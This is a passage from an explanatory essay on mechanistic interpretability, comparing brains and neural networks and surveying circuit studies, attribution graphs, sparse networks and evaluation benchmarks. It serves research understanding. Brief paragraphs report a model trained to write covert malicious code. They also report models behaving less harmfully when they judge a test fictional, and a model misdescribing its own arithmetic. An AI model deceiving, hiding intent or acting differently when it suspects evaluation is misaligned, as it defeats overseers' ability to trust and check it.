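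Paulo and Belrose suggest treating the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of what the model truly uses. This seems right, because if strengthening a feature changes the model's behaviour in the expected way, the feature is useful for control even if another dictionary would have divided the activity differently. A plausible label is much weaker evidence, since sparse autoencoders can find features with plausible labels even in networks with random weights.

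### Where brains may be easier

Olah's list is mostly about access, but a brain's neurons can be grouped by type and location in ways that a transformer's units cannot. Biologists can recognise many types of neuron by their shape, genes and chemistry, and in flies they can find the same types in different animals. Brain regions specialise, and neurons with similar tuning often lie close together, which Mineault and colleagues think might make them easier to interpret. A transformer's units all follow the same rule, and their order within a layer is arbitrary.

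These landmarks help, but they are not an explanation, just as the groups of similar transistors in the 6502 were not. Mineault and colleagues note that modules can also form during training in artificial networks whose units start out equivalent.

A brain's wiring and activity also use energy. *The case for radical optimism about interpretability*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that this favors computations that are concentrated in space and time. In a standard transformer, a unit can use every number in its layer's input with no extra energy. But sparse wiring helped Lappalainen and colleagues mainly when they didn't know the strengths of the connections, and researchers know the exact strengths in an artificial network.

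A brain may also have less need to represent several features with the same neuron. Mineault and colleagues estimate that the brain has at least a hundred times as many neurons and synapses as the largest transformers have units and weights, although the models learn from far more text than anyone could read. They suggest that representations in artificial networks are denser and more tangled than those in brains.

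Still, many biological neurons also respond to mixtures of things, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Sparse autoencoders grew out of 1990s work on how the visual cortex might represent images. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ba (2025) says both fields share the problem, and notes that a decade of much better recordings has not produced a theory of how neurons' activity leads to intelligent behaviour.

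Noise could conceivably also make brains easier to take apart. A neuron in the cortex responds somewhat differently each time an animal sees the same thing, so the brain can't depend on very small differences in activity. It needs a robust code, perhaps one whose features interfere less with one another. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* investigates such a link in artificial networks. But a brain can also cope with noise by spreading the same information over many neurons, in which case silencing any one of them reveals little. Noise also forces experimenters to repeat their measurements. And engineers often add random disturbances when they train artificial networks, so these networks often have to tolerate noise too.

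Biologists can also compare a circuit across related species, which inherit similar brain structures from common ancestors. Separately trained networks have no common ancestor, although they may learn similar things from similar tasks. Barez and colleagues find evidence that such networks develop similar algorithms, but weaker and more fragile evidence that their internal representations converge. An explanation of one model may therefore not apply to another.

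Researchers can, however, change how an artificial network develops. They can limit how many connections it has, or how many units are active at once, so that each feature involves fewer parts. They can also retrain a language model together with a sparse autoencoder whose directions must stay nearly perpendicular, which makes it easier to recover a unique set of features. This control may be a bigger advantage than some on Olah's list, although a network designed to be easy to study may not work the same way as the ordinary model people want to understand.

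Olah made the comparison again in 2026, in a talk to neuroscientists at the Cosyne conference in Lisbon. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, he argued that language models are easier to study than brains, and that if researchers can't figure out the models, they probably can't figure out the brain either. His first claim is well supported as far as access goes. The second is less certain, because researchers might fail with a language model for reasons that don't apply to every part of a brain, such as the model's millions of unlabelled units. The fly's compass, for example, has identifiable cell types and a task that theorists could define in advance, and biologists have explained much of how it works.

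## Which trained networks have been explained from their parts, and how completely?

Researchers have explained small networks far more completely than large ones. The most complete explanation so far is probably of a small transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained only on modular addition, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. In modular addition, numbers start again from zero at a fixed limit, much as hours do on a clock.

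### Addition on a circle

In their main experiment the limit was 113, so the inputs ran from 0 to 112, and 50 + 80 = 130 became 17. The transformer had a single layer with 512 ordinary units and four attention heads, which work in parallel, each moving its own information between tokens. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got the training sums right but did badly on the test sums for thousands more passes through the training data. After about 10,000 passes, it began to get nearly all the test sums right.

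To see how it adds, imagine the numbers evenly spaced around a circle, with the number a at the angle 2πa/113. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and a sum that passes 112 simply continues past the starting point. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

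sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The number 50 lies at 159.3 degrees, with cosine −0.935 and sine 0.354. The number 80 lies at 254.9 degrees, with cosine −0.261 and sine −0.965. The identities give the sum a cosine of 0.586 and a sine of 0.811, which correspond to 54.2 degrees, the position of 17.

The network then scores every candidate answer c by how close its angle is to that of the sum:

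score(c) = cos(2π(a + b − c)/113)

For c = 17, a + b − c is 113, a full turn, so the score is 1, the highest possible. But 16 and 18 score 0.998. The network converts scores into probabilities, so if it used only one circle, it would have to multiply the scores by a very large number to make 17 clearly more probable than 16 or 18.

It therefore uses several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. On circle k, the number a lies at the angle 2πka/113. When k is 14, numbers that are eight apart become neighbours, so 25 scores 0.998 and 18 only 0.712. Every circle has near misses, but they are different on each circle, and only the correct answer does well on all of them. The full score is a sum over the circles the network uses:

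score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The last column of the table averages over these five, with equal weights for simplicity.

| Candidate c | Circle 1 alone | Circle 14 alone | Average of the five circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 18 | 0.998 | 0.712 | −0.39 |
| 25 | 0.903 | 0.998 | 0.28 |
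| 33 | 0.630 | 0.994 | 0.52 |

No wrong answer averages more than 0.52, so the network can pick out 17 easily.

Nanda and colleagues found the circles in the weights and then tested whether the network depended on them. The stored representations of the inputs consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at six frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of these. For 433 of the 512 units, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variation in activity. When the researchers replaced these units' activity with the formula's values, the network's accuracy did not change, and its loss, a measure of error that also counts how confident its correct answers are, rose by only 3 per cent. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores seriously harmed the network's performance. Removing everything else from the scores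 cut the loss by 70 per cent.

So the simplified algorithm did the task better than the network it came from. This is strong evidence that the network uses the circles to compute its answers, but it also means the description is not exact. The formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the output scores, and 79 units don't fit the simple pattern. The researchers say they fully reverse engineered the algorithm, which is fair for the procedure but slightly overstated for the network. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) still considered it challenging to understand fully how transformers do modular addition, particularly in theory.

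The explanation also showed why the network seemed, from its test results, to learn addition all at once. Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could measure how well it performed earlier in training with those frequencies alone. The circles took shape between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the network still did poorly on new sums. Its performance improved suddenly afterwards, when training removed the memorised answers.

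### The same sums by another route

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a slight change to the network can produce a different algorithm. Using a limit of 59, they compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention always gave both inputs equal weight. The ordinary transformer used the method above, which they call the Clock. It multiplies numbers that depend on the two inputs, which attention can do. The transformer without adjustable attention used a method they call the Pizza, which needs only averages and absolute values.

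The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two inputs on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 6 and 10 all add up to 4. The midpoints of all three pairs lie on the line through 2 and the centre, though the midpoint of 6 and 10 is on the opposite side of the centre from 2. Every sum has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line closest to the midpoint. The regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza.

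The method fails when the inputs are opposite each other. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are different. This weakness appears in the formula for the score:

score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Here p is the limit. The second factor is the Clock's score, and the first shrinks towards zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues could therefore tell the algorithms apart by checking whether the network's confidence depended on the difference between the inputs. In the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in each circle's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. Using several circles largely compensates for the low scores of opposite inputs, since inputs that are opposite on one circle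 usually aren't opposite on another.

Both kinds of network can answer every sum correctly, so their answers don't distinguish them, as with the XOR and NAND versions of the one-bit adder. When the researchers gradually let the attention vary more, trained networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. Some networks seemed to use a mixture.

Zhong and colleagues report in their appendices that only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers they trained arranged the numbers in circles, by their strict measure. Among those with two, three or four layers, between 6 and 12 per cent did. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for future work. The two well-understood algorithms may therefore describe only a minority of the networks that learn this task, at least across the range of designs the researchers tried.

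The Clock and the Pizza may also be more alike than they look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 15 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. Similarly, a circle with k = 14 narrows the 113 possible sums to a few groups spaced about eight apart, and the other circles rule out the wrong groups. At this level of description, the two networks do the same thing. Marr's algorithmic level evidently contains several levels of description, so whether two networks share an algorithm depends on which one a researcher chooses.

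### Curve detectors written by hand

Cammarata and colleagues (2021) had earlier tried to explain part of a network that does something useful, the image classifier InceptionV1. In *Curve Circuits*, they studied units that respond to curves at particular orientations. Researchers have found such curve detectors in every image network they have examined closely.

A curve is roughly a series of short lines whose angle changes gradually. A curve detector can therefore add up the responses of line detectors whose angles follow the arc, and subtract the responses of those that would fit a curve bending the other way. The network learns a rotated copy of this pattern for each orientation, which makes the weights much easier to interpret.

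The researchers then built curve detectors by hand. They wrote a small program that used the principles they had worked out to set the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, without any training. When shown artificial curves across a range of radii and orientations, the hand-built units responded approximately as the trained ones did.

This comes close to the strict test that Jonas and Kording described for a brain region, which is to understand it well enough to build a replacement. The test is harder than labelling units, because a wrong idea about how the lines combine would probably produce a detector that responds to the wrong things. But a comparison on clean artificial curves is weaker evidence of how the two sets respond to everything else in a photograph.

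The inventory of curve detectors was also incomplete. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1 and found more curve detectors, at orientations that the known units didn't cover. Some units that earlier researchers couldn't interpret contributed to interpretable features. Cammarata and colleagues had explained a family of units that were easy to interpret, but the network also processed curves outside that family.

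### Who got the drink?

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 language model, predicts who receives something in a sentence. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. They chose the task partly because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

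They worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces only what one component sends to certain others. Three attention heads, the name movers, copied a name from earlier in the sentence to the end. Four others steered the name movers' attention away from "John". These four depended on heads that detected that "John" had already appeared. The signal the four sent to the name movers was mainly the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself, so the model used something like a pointer.

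The full circuit has 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, or 18 per cent. The researchers describe it as 1.1 per cent of the model because they count each head separately at every position in the sentence.

To measure the circuit's faithfulness, Wang and colleagues silenced every head outside it and compared the scores for the two names. In the full model, "Mary" scored 3.56 higher than "John" on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. With only the circuit active, the gap was 3.10, or odds of about 22 to 1, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the difference in scores.

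This figure depends partly on how the researchers silenced the heads. They replaced each head's activity with its average on similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This removed information about which name was repeated but kept information about grammar, so the silenced heads still supplied some of what the circuit needed. Setting the activity to zero instead gave noisy results. The researchers also left all the model's blocks of ordinary units in place. When they silenced every block after the first, the model could no longer do the task, so the circuit relies on parts whose role they didn't explain.

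When the researchers silenced all three name movers, the gap between the names fell by only 5 per cent, because eight other heads took over. The researchers suspect that the model acquired these backups because its training included randomly switching off parts of the network. Craver's test for the parts of a mechanism has trouble with this kind of redundancy.

A simpler circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as the full circuit, so a good faithfulness score did not mean that the researchers had found everything. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested whether the circuit and the whole model responded in the same way when more parts were removed. Removing random parts of the circuit, or all the heads of one type, affected both similarly. But when a program searched for the removals that would best expose a difference, the gap between the names in the circuit differed from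 the gap in the model by up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the original gap.

The researchers also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer "John" 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Adding another mention of John instead had no such effect. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

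The later paper *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets only about 80 per cent of these sentences right. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the model ranked "Mary" above "John" 99.3 per cent of the time, but ranking "Mary" above every other word is presumably harder. The circuit explains why the model ranks one name above the other, but it leaves many of the model's failures unexplained.

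The circuit's fame has also made it less useful for testing new methods. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) asked the language model GPT-5 about it, and GPT-5 described the main types of head from memory but wrongly credited the work to Anthropic. An AI agent that appears to discover this circuit may therefore be recalling the original paper, the same problem that made the 6502 unsuitable for testing agents.

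### One prompt at a time in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied a more automated approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. They first trained about 30 million features to stand in for the model's blocks of ordinary units. This substitute resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts each block's output instead of reconstructing existing activity.

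For a given prompt, the researchers ran the original model, recorded where its attention went, and held this fixed in the substitute model. They also added an error term for whatever the substitute got wrong, so that its output on that prompt matched the original's. With the attention and error terms fixed, they could calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one. The result is an attribution graph, a partial map of the steps from the prompt to the answer. They treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

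One of their examples is addition. For 36 + 59, the graph contained two sets of features working in parallel. One roughly estimated the total, and the other computed the last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When someone asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the 1, as taught in schools, which did not match the procedure in the graph.

In another example, a model wrote a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for the word "rabbit" became active before the model had written any of the new line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes this as choosing the final word first and then finding a sentence that leads to it. A program that chooses one word at a time need not work this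 way, so the researchers could not have assumed it without the experiment.

But they obtained a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published cases from those successes. Even for these, the graphs cover only a fraction of the computation, and a person needs hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. The error terms contain computation that the features failed to capture. The graphs also treat attention as fixed, so for the sentence about Mary and John, a graph would leave out how the network selects which name to attend to, which was most of the computation.

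Each graph also describes a single prompt. Given the graph for 36 + 59, the model probably adds other two-digit numbers in a similar way, but researchers have to check this separately. Nanda and colleagues' formula, by contrast, covers all 12,769 sums their network can be given.

### Networks trained to be legible

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid these problems by training networks that are easier to take apart (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A unit with so few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated features.

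The networks were tested on 20 small tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, a program searched for the circuit, the smallest set of components that could still do the task with all the others held at their average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit badly damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

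The simplest example is a circuit that closes quoted text in Python with the right kind of quotation mark. It has 12 components and nine connections. One unit in the first layer detects that a token is an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers had found individual units that tracked quotation marks and brackets in older networks about a decade earlier. In this circuit, they could also follow every connection from the input to the answer.

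A second circuit closes a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the preceding text, and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose two of ten tokens are opening brackets. The average is 0.2, compared with 0.1 for one bracket, so a threshold of 0.15 separates the two cases. But two brackets in 20 tokens also give 0.1, so the circuit should misclassify a long nested list as flat.

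Gao and colleagues found this error in the full network. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the first error too. That error is better evidence than the trick with Mary's good day, because few people who didn't know about the averaging would guess that a longer list would change the answer.

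These networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary networks of the same ability. Removing more connections from a network of fixed size makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Making the network wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant gives simpler circuits and better predictions, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits legible beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect anyone to build leading models this way.

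Researchers who train small sparse networks hope that these will help explain ordinary ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with translators that converted the activity of each layer in one network into activity in the other. They changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary network, which then became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. The approach assumes that the two networks work the same way, and two successful interventions are weak evidence for this.

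*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the non-zero weights in such networks can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary network, Pythia-70m. This supports the idea that sparse training changes the whole network rather than a few well-chosen circuits. But a list of explained weights could still be very long, and a reader would have to work out what they do together, as with the transistors of the 6502.

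### Words that a model is ready to say

In the most recent large study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) examined what a model represents at a given moment rather than tracing its procedures step by step. They looked for activity in Anthropic's models that makes them more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later.

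Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from a small change to the activity h at some layer ℓ and measures how it affects the activity at the final layer, for the current token and all later ones. The result is a table of rates of change, which mathematicians call a Jacobian. The researchers averaged this table over many positions in 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying the activity at layer ℓ by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every word. The highest-scoring words are the ones this activity would, on average, make the model output.

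Averaging over texts separates a general tendency to produce a word from how that tendency is used in one particular text. It also discards effects that depend on context. In the two-unit adder from the beginning, a small increase in input A raises the sum digit for 0 + 0 but lowers it for 1 + 1. The average effect over these two cases is zero, even though A affects the digit in both.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens returned words such as "halfway" and "done" that appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. In a model they had trained to write malicious code, the lens returned "secretly" and "trick". When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complicated reasoning. In some safety tests, the lens returned "fake" and "fictional", and removing these representations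 could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

The researchers compare these representations to a global workspace, which in one theory of the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, a leading proponent of that theory, questioned the team while it was still working on the paper. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that some of the findings came partly in response to their queries. A Hugging Face post, *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on an openly available model and notes that the results don't settle whether Claude has experiences.

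The study explains much less of the model from its parts than the comparison with a workspace might suggest. The lens can show that "halfway" is among the words a model is ready to use, but not how the model kept count. Its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the model. It works only for concepts that correspond to a single token, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to phrases. They also say that most of the model's features lie outside the representations they studied, and that these other features support a great deal of automatic processing, including much of what writing a fluent sentence requires.

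### Starting from an answer

In nearly all these cases, the researchers began with a task whose correct answer they could state. They knew that angles add, that a quotation mark must match its partner, and which person received the drink. They therefore knew what to look for, just as the theory of a ring of neurons guided biologists to the fly's compass. Nanda and colleagues recognised the sines and cosines because they already knew the mathematics. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) note in *A Toy Model of Universality* that this method is specific to modular addition. Zhong and colleagues did not explain the networks with non-circular arrangements, which nobody had already described mathematically.

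The researchers also chose cases that looked manageable. Gao and colleagues picked three circuits that seemed simple and spent about a day analysing each by hand. Wang and colleagues briefly examined the next larger model, GPT-2 medium, and found that some of the heads that directly affected the answer did not attend to either name, so their explanation would need changes to fit that model. Anthropic wrote in its post about Haiku that developers don't understand how models do most of what they do, and we can't tell from the explained examples how typical they are of the rest.

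Finding a circuit without first choosing a task would be a much stronger result. To judge how feasible this would be in their sparse networks, which were trained to be legible, Gao and colleagues counted the connections into and out of each circuit's main components. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections, nine of which the circuit uses, and the researchers were optimistic that someone could find this circuit from the weights alone. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and components omitted from their description add another 1,217. They thought this circuit would probably be difficult to trace without knowing the task.

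## How can a correct explanation be told from an incorrect one?

An explanation of a network can be detailed, plausible and wrong. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that the pleasure of understanding is "often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". Jonas and Kording could check their findings about the 6502 against its engineers' design. Researchers who study GPT-2 have no such design, so they need other ways to check whether their methods give correct answers.

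### Networks with a known answer

Lindsay, a neuroscientist, proposed testing neuroscience's methods on trained neural networks, which resemble brains more closely than a microprocessor does and are just as open to experiment. She would give each trial of a method one of four grades. The lowest is for results that nobody can interpret, the second for results that offer some intuition but don't suggest an experiment, the third for results that suggest an experiment, and the highest for results that the experiment confirms.

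Lindsay's example is a network that recognises handwritten digits in noisy images. A statistical method may separate the network's activity into patterns that depend on the digit and patterns that depend on the noise. If the network handles the two separately, removing the noise patterns should help it recognise digits. If removing them doesn't help, the separation is appealing but doesn't explain how the network works. Lindsay also wants researchers to choose the methods and networks in advance and publish every result, because otherwise failures tend to go unreported.

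She sees an advantage in using networks whose algorithms nobody knows. A researcher who knows the answer may steer a method towards it without noticing, and testing a method on a network chosen for its simple algorithm doesn't show whether the method would find a complicated one. The concern is reasonable, because Nanda and others relied heavily on knowing what to look for. But an experiment that supports an explanation is good evidence only if an incorrect explanation would probably have failed it. Researchers need some networks with known algorithms to find out how often incorrect explanations pass.

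One way to get such a network is to use Tracr, a compiler released in 2023 that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. These weights are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them may still fail on an ordinary network. InterpBench, a collection from 2024, instead contains networks trained so that chosen parts carry out a chosen algorithm.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, borrowed this idea for a benchmark of interpretability methods. They used four ordinary language models and one network that they had trained to solve the Mary-and-John task with a known circuit. For the ordinary models, they could only measure each circuit's faithfulness, which they defined as

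faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing)).

Here m is the difference between the scores of two candidate answers, and "nothing" is the model with all its components ablated. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit produces the same difference as the whole model. Each method ranks connections or components by importance. Mueller and colleagues used each ranking to build circuits of ten sizes, then measured how far their faithfulness was from 1 on average.

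Researchers could check the connections directly in the network whose circuit was known. They scored a method by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit above a randomly chosen one from outside it.

| How the method ranks connections | Distance from GPT-2 small's behaviour (0 is best) | Score on the known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.44 |
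| Patching each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Fast estimate of patching | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Fast estimate of replacing activity with its average | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| More careful estimate, averaged over changes to the inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| More careful estimate, averaged over changes to the activity | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Similarity between connected components, without interventions | 0.42 | 0.71 |

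Most of the methods clearly beat random ranking on both measures, which supports the researchers' view that the field has made real progress. But the methods with the most faithful circuits were not always the best at finding the true one. Patching each connection in turn did best on GPT-2 small but worse than random on the known circuit. The researchers suggest that it may have done badly there because it is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples. It also tests each connection separately, which can be misleading when several connections work together. The two columns come from different networks, and one known circuit is limited evidence. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that the method with the most faithful circuits has found the right connections.

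The benchmark also tests whether a variable in an algorithm corresponds to something in a network. It uses an interchange intervention, which makes the same swap in both and compares the results. For example, when we add 17 and 25 by the school method, 7 + 5 makes 12 and we carry the 1. In 30 + 47, nothing carries. If we run the school method on 17 + 25 but use the carry from 30 + 47, we get 32 instead of 42. A researcher who thinks that certain features in a language model represent the carry can replace their activity on 17 + 25 with their activity on 30 + 47. If the model also outputs 32, that is some evidence that those features represent the carry.

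Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the algorithm and the network give the same answer. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network when every intervention on the algorithm has the same effect as the matching intervention on the network.

Mueller and colleagues tried several ways of choosing what to swap. In Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, they looked for the carry in arithmetic problems and the position of the right answer in easy multiple-choice science questions. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy, averaged over layers.

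| What the researchers swapped | Position of the answer | Carry |
|---|---|---|
| Directions trained to match the variable | 74% | 54% |
| Individual units | 69% | 47% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 55% | 38% |

Sparse autoencoder features did no better than individual units, although researchers developed the features to improve on those units. The comparison covers only a few variables and publicly available autoencoders, but these are the conditions in which a researcher would want to use such features.

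The low scores for the carry are harder to interpret, because nobody knows which algorithm Llama uses to add. Even in the best layer, the trained directions reached only 65 per cent. Perhaps no method found the right features, or perhaps Llama doesn't carry at all. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, seemed to add by combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact last digit.

### What random networks can pass

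Researchers can also test a method on a system that has nothing for it to find. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. These transformers had learned nothing, so a good measure of whether features reveal learned computation should have given them much lower scores than trained transformers.

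One common measure uses a language model to write a label for each feature, then checks how well the label predicts when the feature is active. On this measure, features from the random transformers scored surprisingly close to features from trained ones. This is probably because text has structure of its own, which a random network scrambles but doesn't erase. If a feature is active only on the word "dog", the label "dog" is accurate in either network, even though the network didn't have to learn anything for the feature to exist.

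In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained networks and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. Their three baselines used random values to constrain either the directions of the features or when the features are active.

| Measure | Best-matching random baselines | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| How well labels fit the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
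| Finding a given property with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the network's behaviour as intended | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row matters most for people who use features to control a model. A feature may help change the model's behaviour, but if partly random features work as well, this success is not evidence that the autoencoder has found the features the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current measures can't confirm that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. The same measures can't rule it out either, because they don't reliably distinguish meaningful features from random ones.

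### Two formulas for one truth table

A random control can show that a test is too easy, but several different explanations may still pass a harder test. An explanation is identifiable under a set of criteria if it is the only one that meets them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual criteria in mechanistic interpretability make explanations identifiable. They used networks small enough for a computer to check a very large number of possible explanations.

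Their main example was XOR, the function that gives an adder's sum digit. Logic gates can compute it in many ways, including

- either but not both: (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
- one without the other: (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

| A | B | A OR B | A AND B | A AND NOT B | B AND NOT A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
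| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formulas give the same output for every input but differ in the steps in between. "Either but not both" treats the inputs 0, 1 and 1, 0 identically from its first step, while "one without the other" keeps them apart until the last step. If one researcher claims that a set of units computes XOR by the first formula and another claims that it uses the second, they disagree about what the network represents.

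Interchange interventions can sometimes settle such a disagreement. In the two-unit adder from the beginning, P equals A + B, Q is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the sum digit is P − 2Q. We can read P as "A OR B", which is true whenever P is above zero, and Q as "A AND B". Replacing Q's value on 1 + 0 with its value on 1 + 1 changes the output to −1. This seemingly meaningless result counts as 0 if we treat every output above 0.5 as 1 and all others as 0. The explanation "either but not both" also gives 0 after the same swap. It agrees with the adder on every other swap of P, Q or both, so its accuracy is 100 per cent.

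The formula "one without the other" can't pass this test. If it were correct, then when the adder runs on 0 + 0, replacing the variable "A AND NOT B" with its value from 1 + 0 would change the output to 1, and replacing it with its value from 0 + 1 would leave the output at 0. But P and Q have the same values on 1 + 0 as on 0 + 1, so no swap of their activity could produce both results. In this network, only one of the two formulas passes.

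The usual tests did not settle which explanation was correct for Méloux and colleagues' network, which had two hidden layers of three units each. The researchers first looked for circuits by running every possible combination of units and connections as a separate network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read every unit in these circuits as a logic gate.

Such a reading sorts a unit's activity into 0s and 1s, and it has to be consistent with the readings of the units that feed into it. In the adder, reading P as "A AND B" would mean counting only a value of 2 as 1. P and Q would then both be 0 on 0 + 0 and on 1 + 0. This reading fails because the sum digit differs between these cases, and no gate can give different outputs for identical inputs. The consistency test rules out some explanations, but the 85 circuits still had an average of 535.8 consistent readings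 each, or about 45,500 in total.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, from algorithm to network. They chose two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched for sets of units whose activity matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. They listed 56 distinct XOR formulas built from AND, OR and NOT for a network of this depth, so a search for all of them might well have found more mappings.

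Not every pair of these mappings disagrees in an important way. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Someone who only wants to know the algorithm might treat all the mappings for one formula as a single explanation. But two different algorithms passed perfectly, so even they would not have had a unique answer.

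Widening each hidden layer from two units to five increased the number of explanations. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit figures are underestimates because the researchers had to skip the larger circuits.

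Training a network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, but showed no clear change beyond that. This makes sense because a network that computes several gates has less spare capacity. XOR is also an unusually simple task for such a test. It has only four possible inputs, so a unit's activity across them is four numbers, which can often be sorted into 0s and 1s in several ways.

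### When every algorithm fits

In these tests, each variable in an algorithm corresponded to a unit or a group of units. If a network stores its features as directions in the joint activity of many units, researchers need a more flexible comparison. They translate the activity into a new set of numbers, swap some of these numbers, and translate the result back. Most researchers use a linear translation, which amounts to rotating the axes along which they measure the activity, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear translations.

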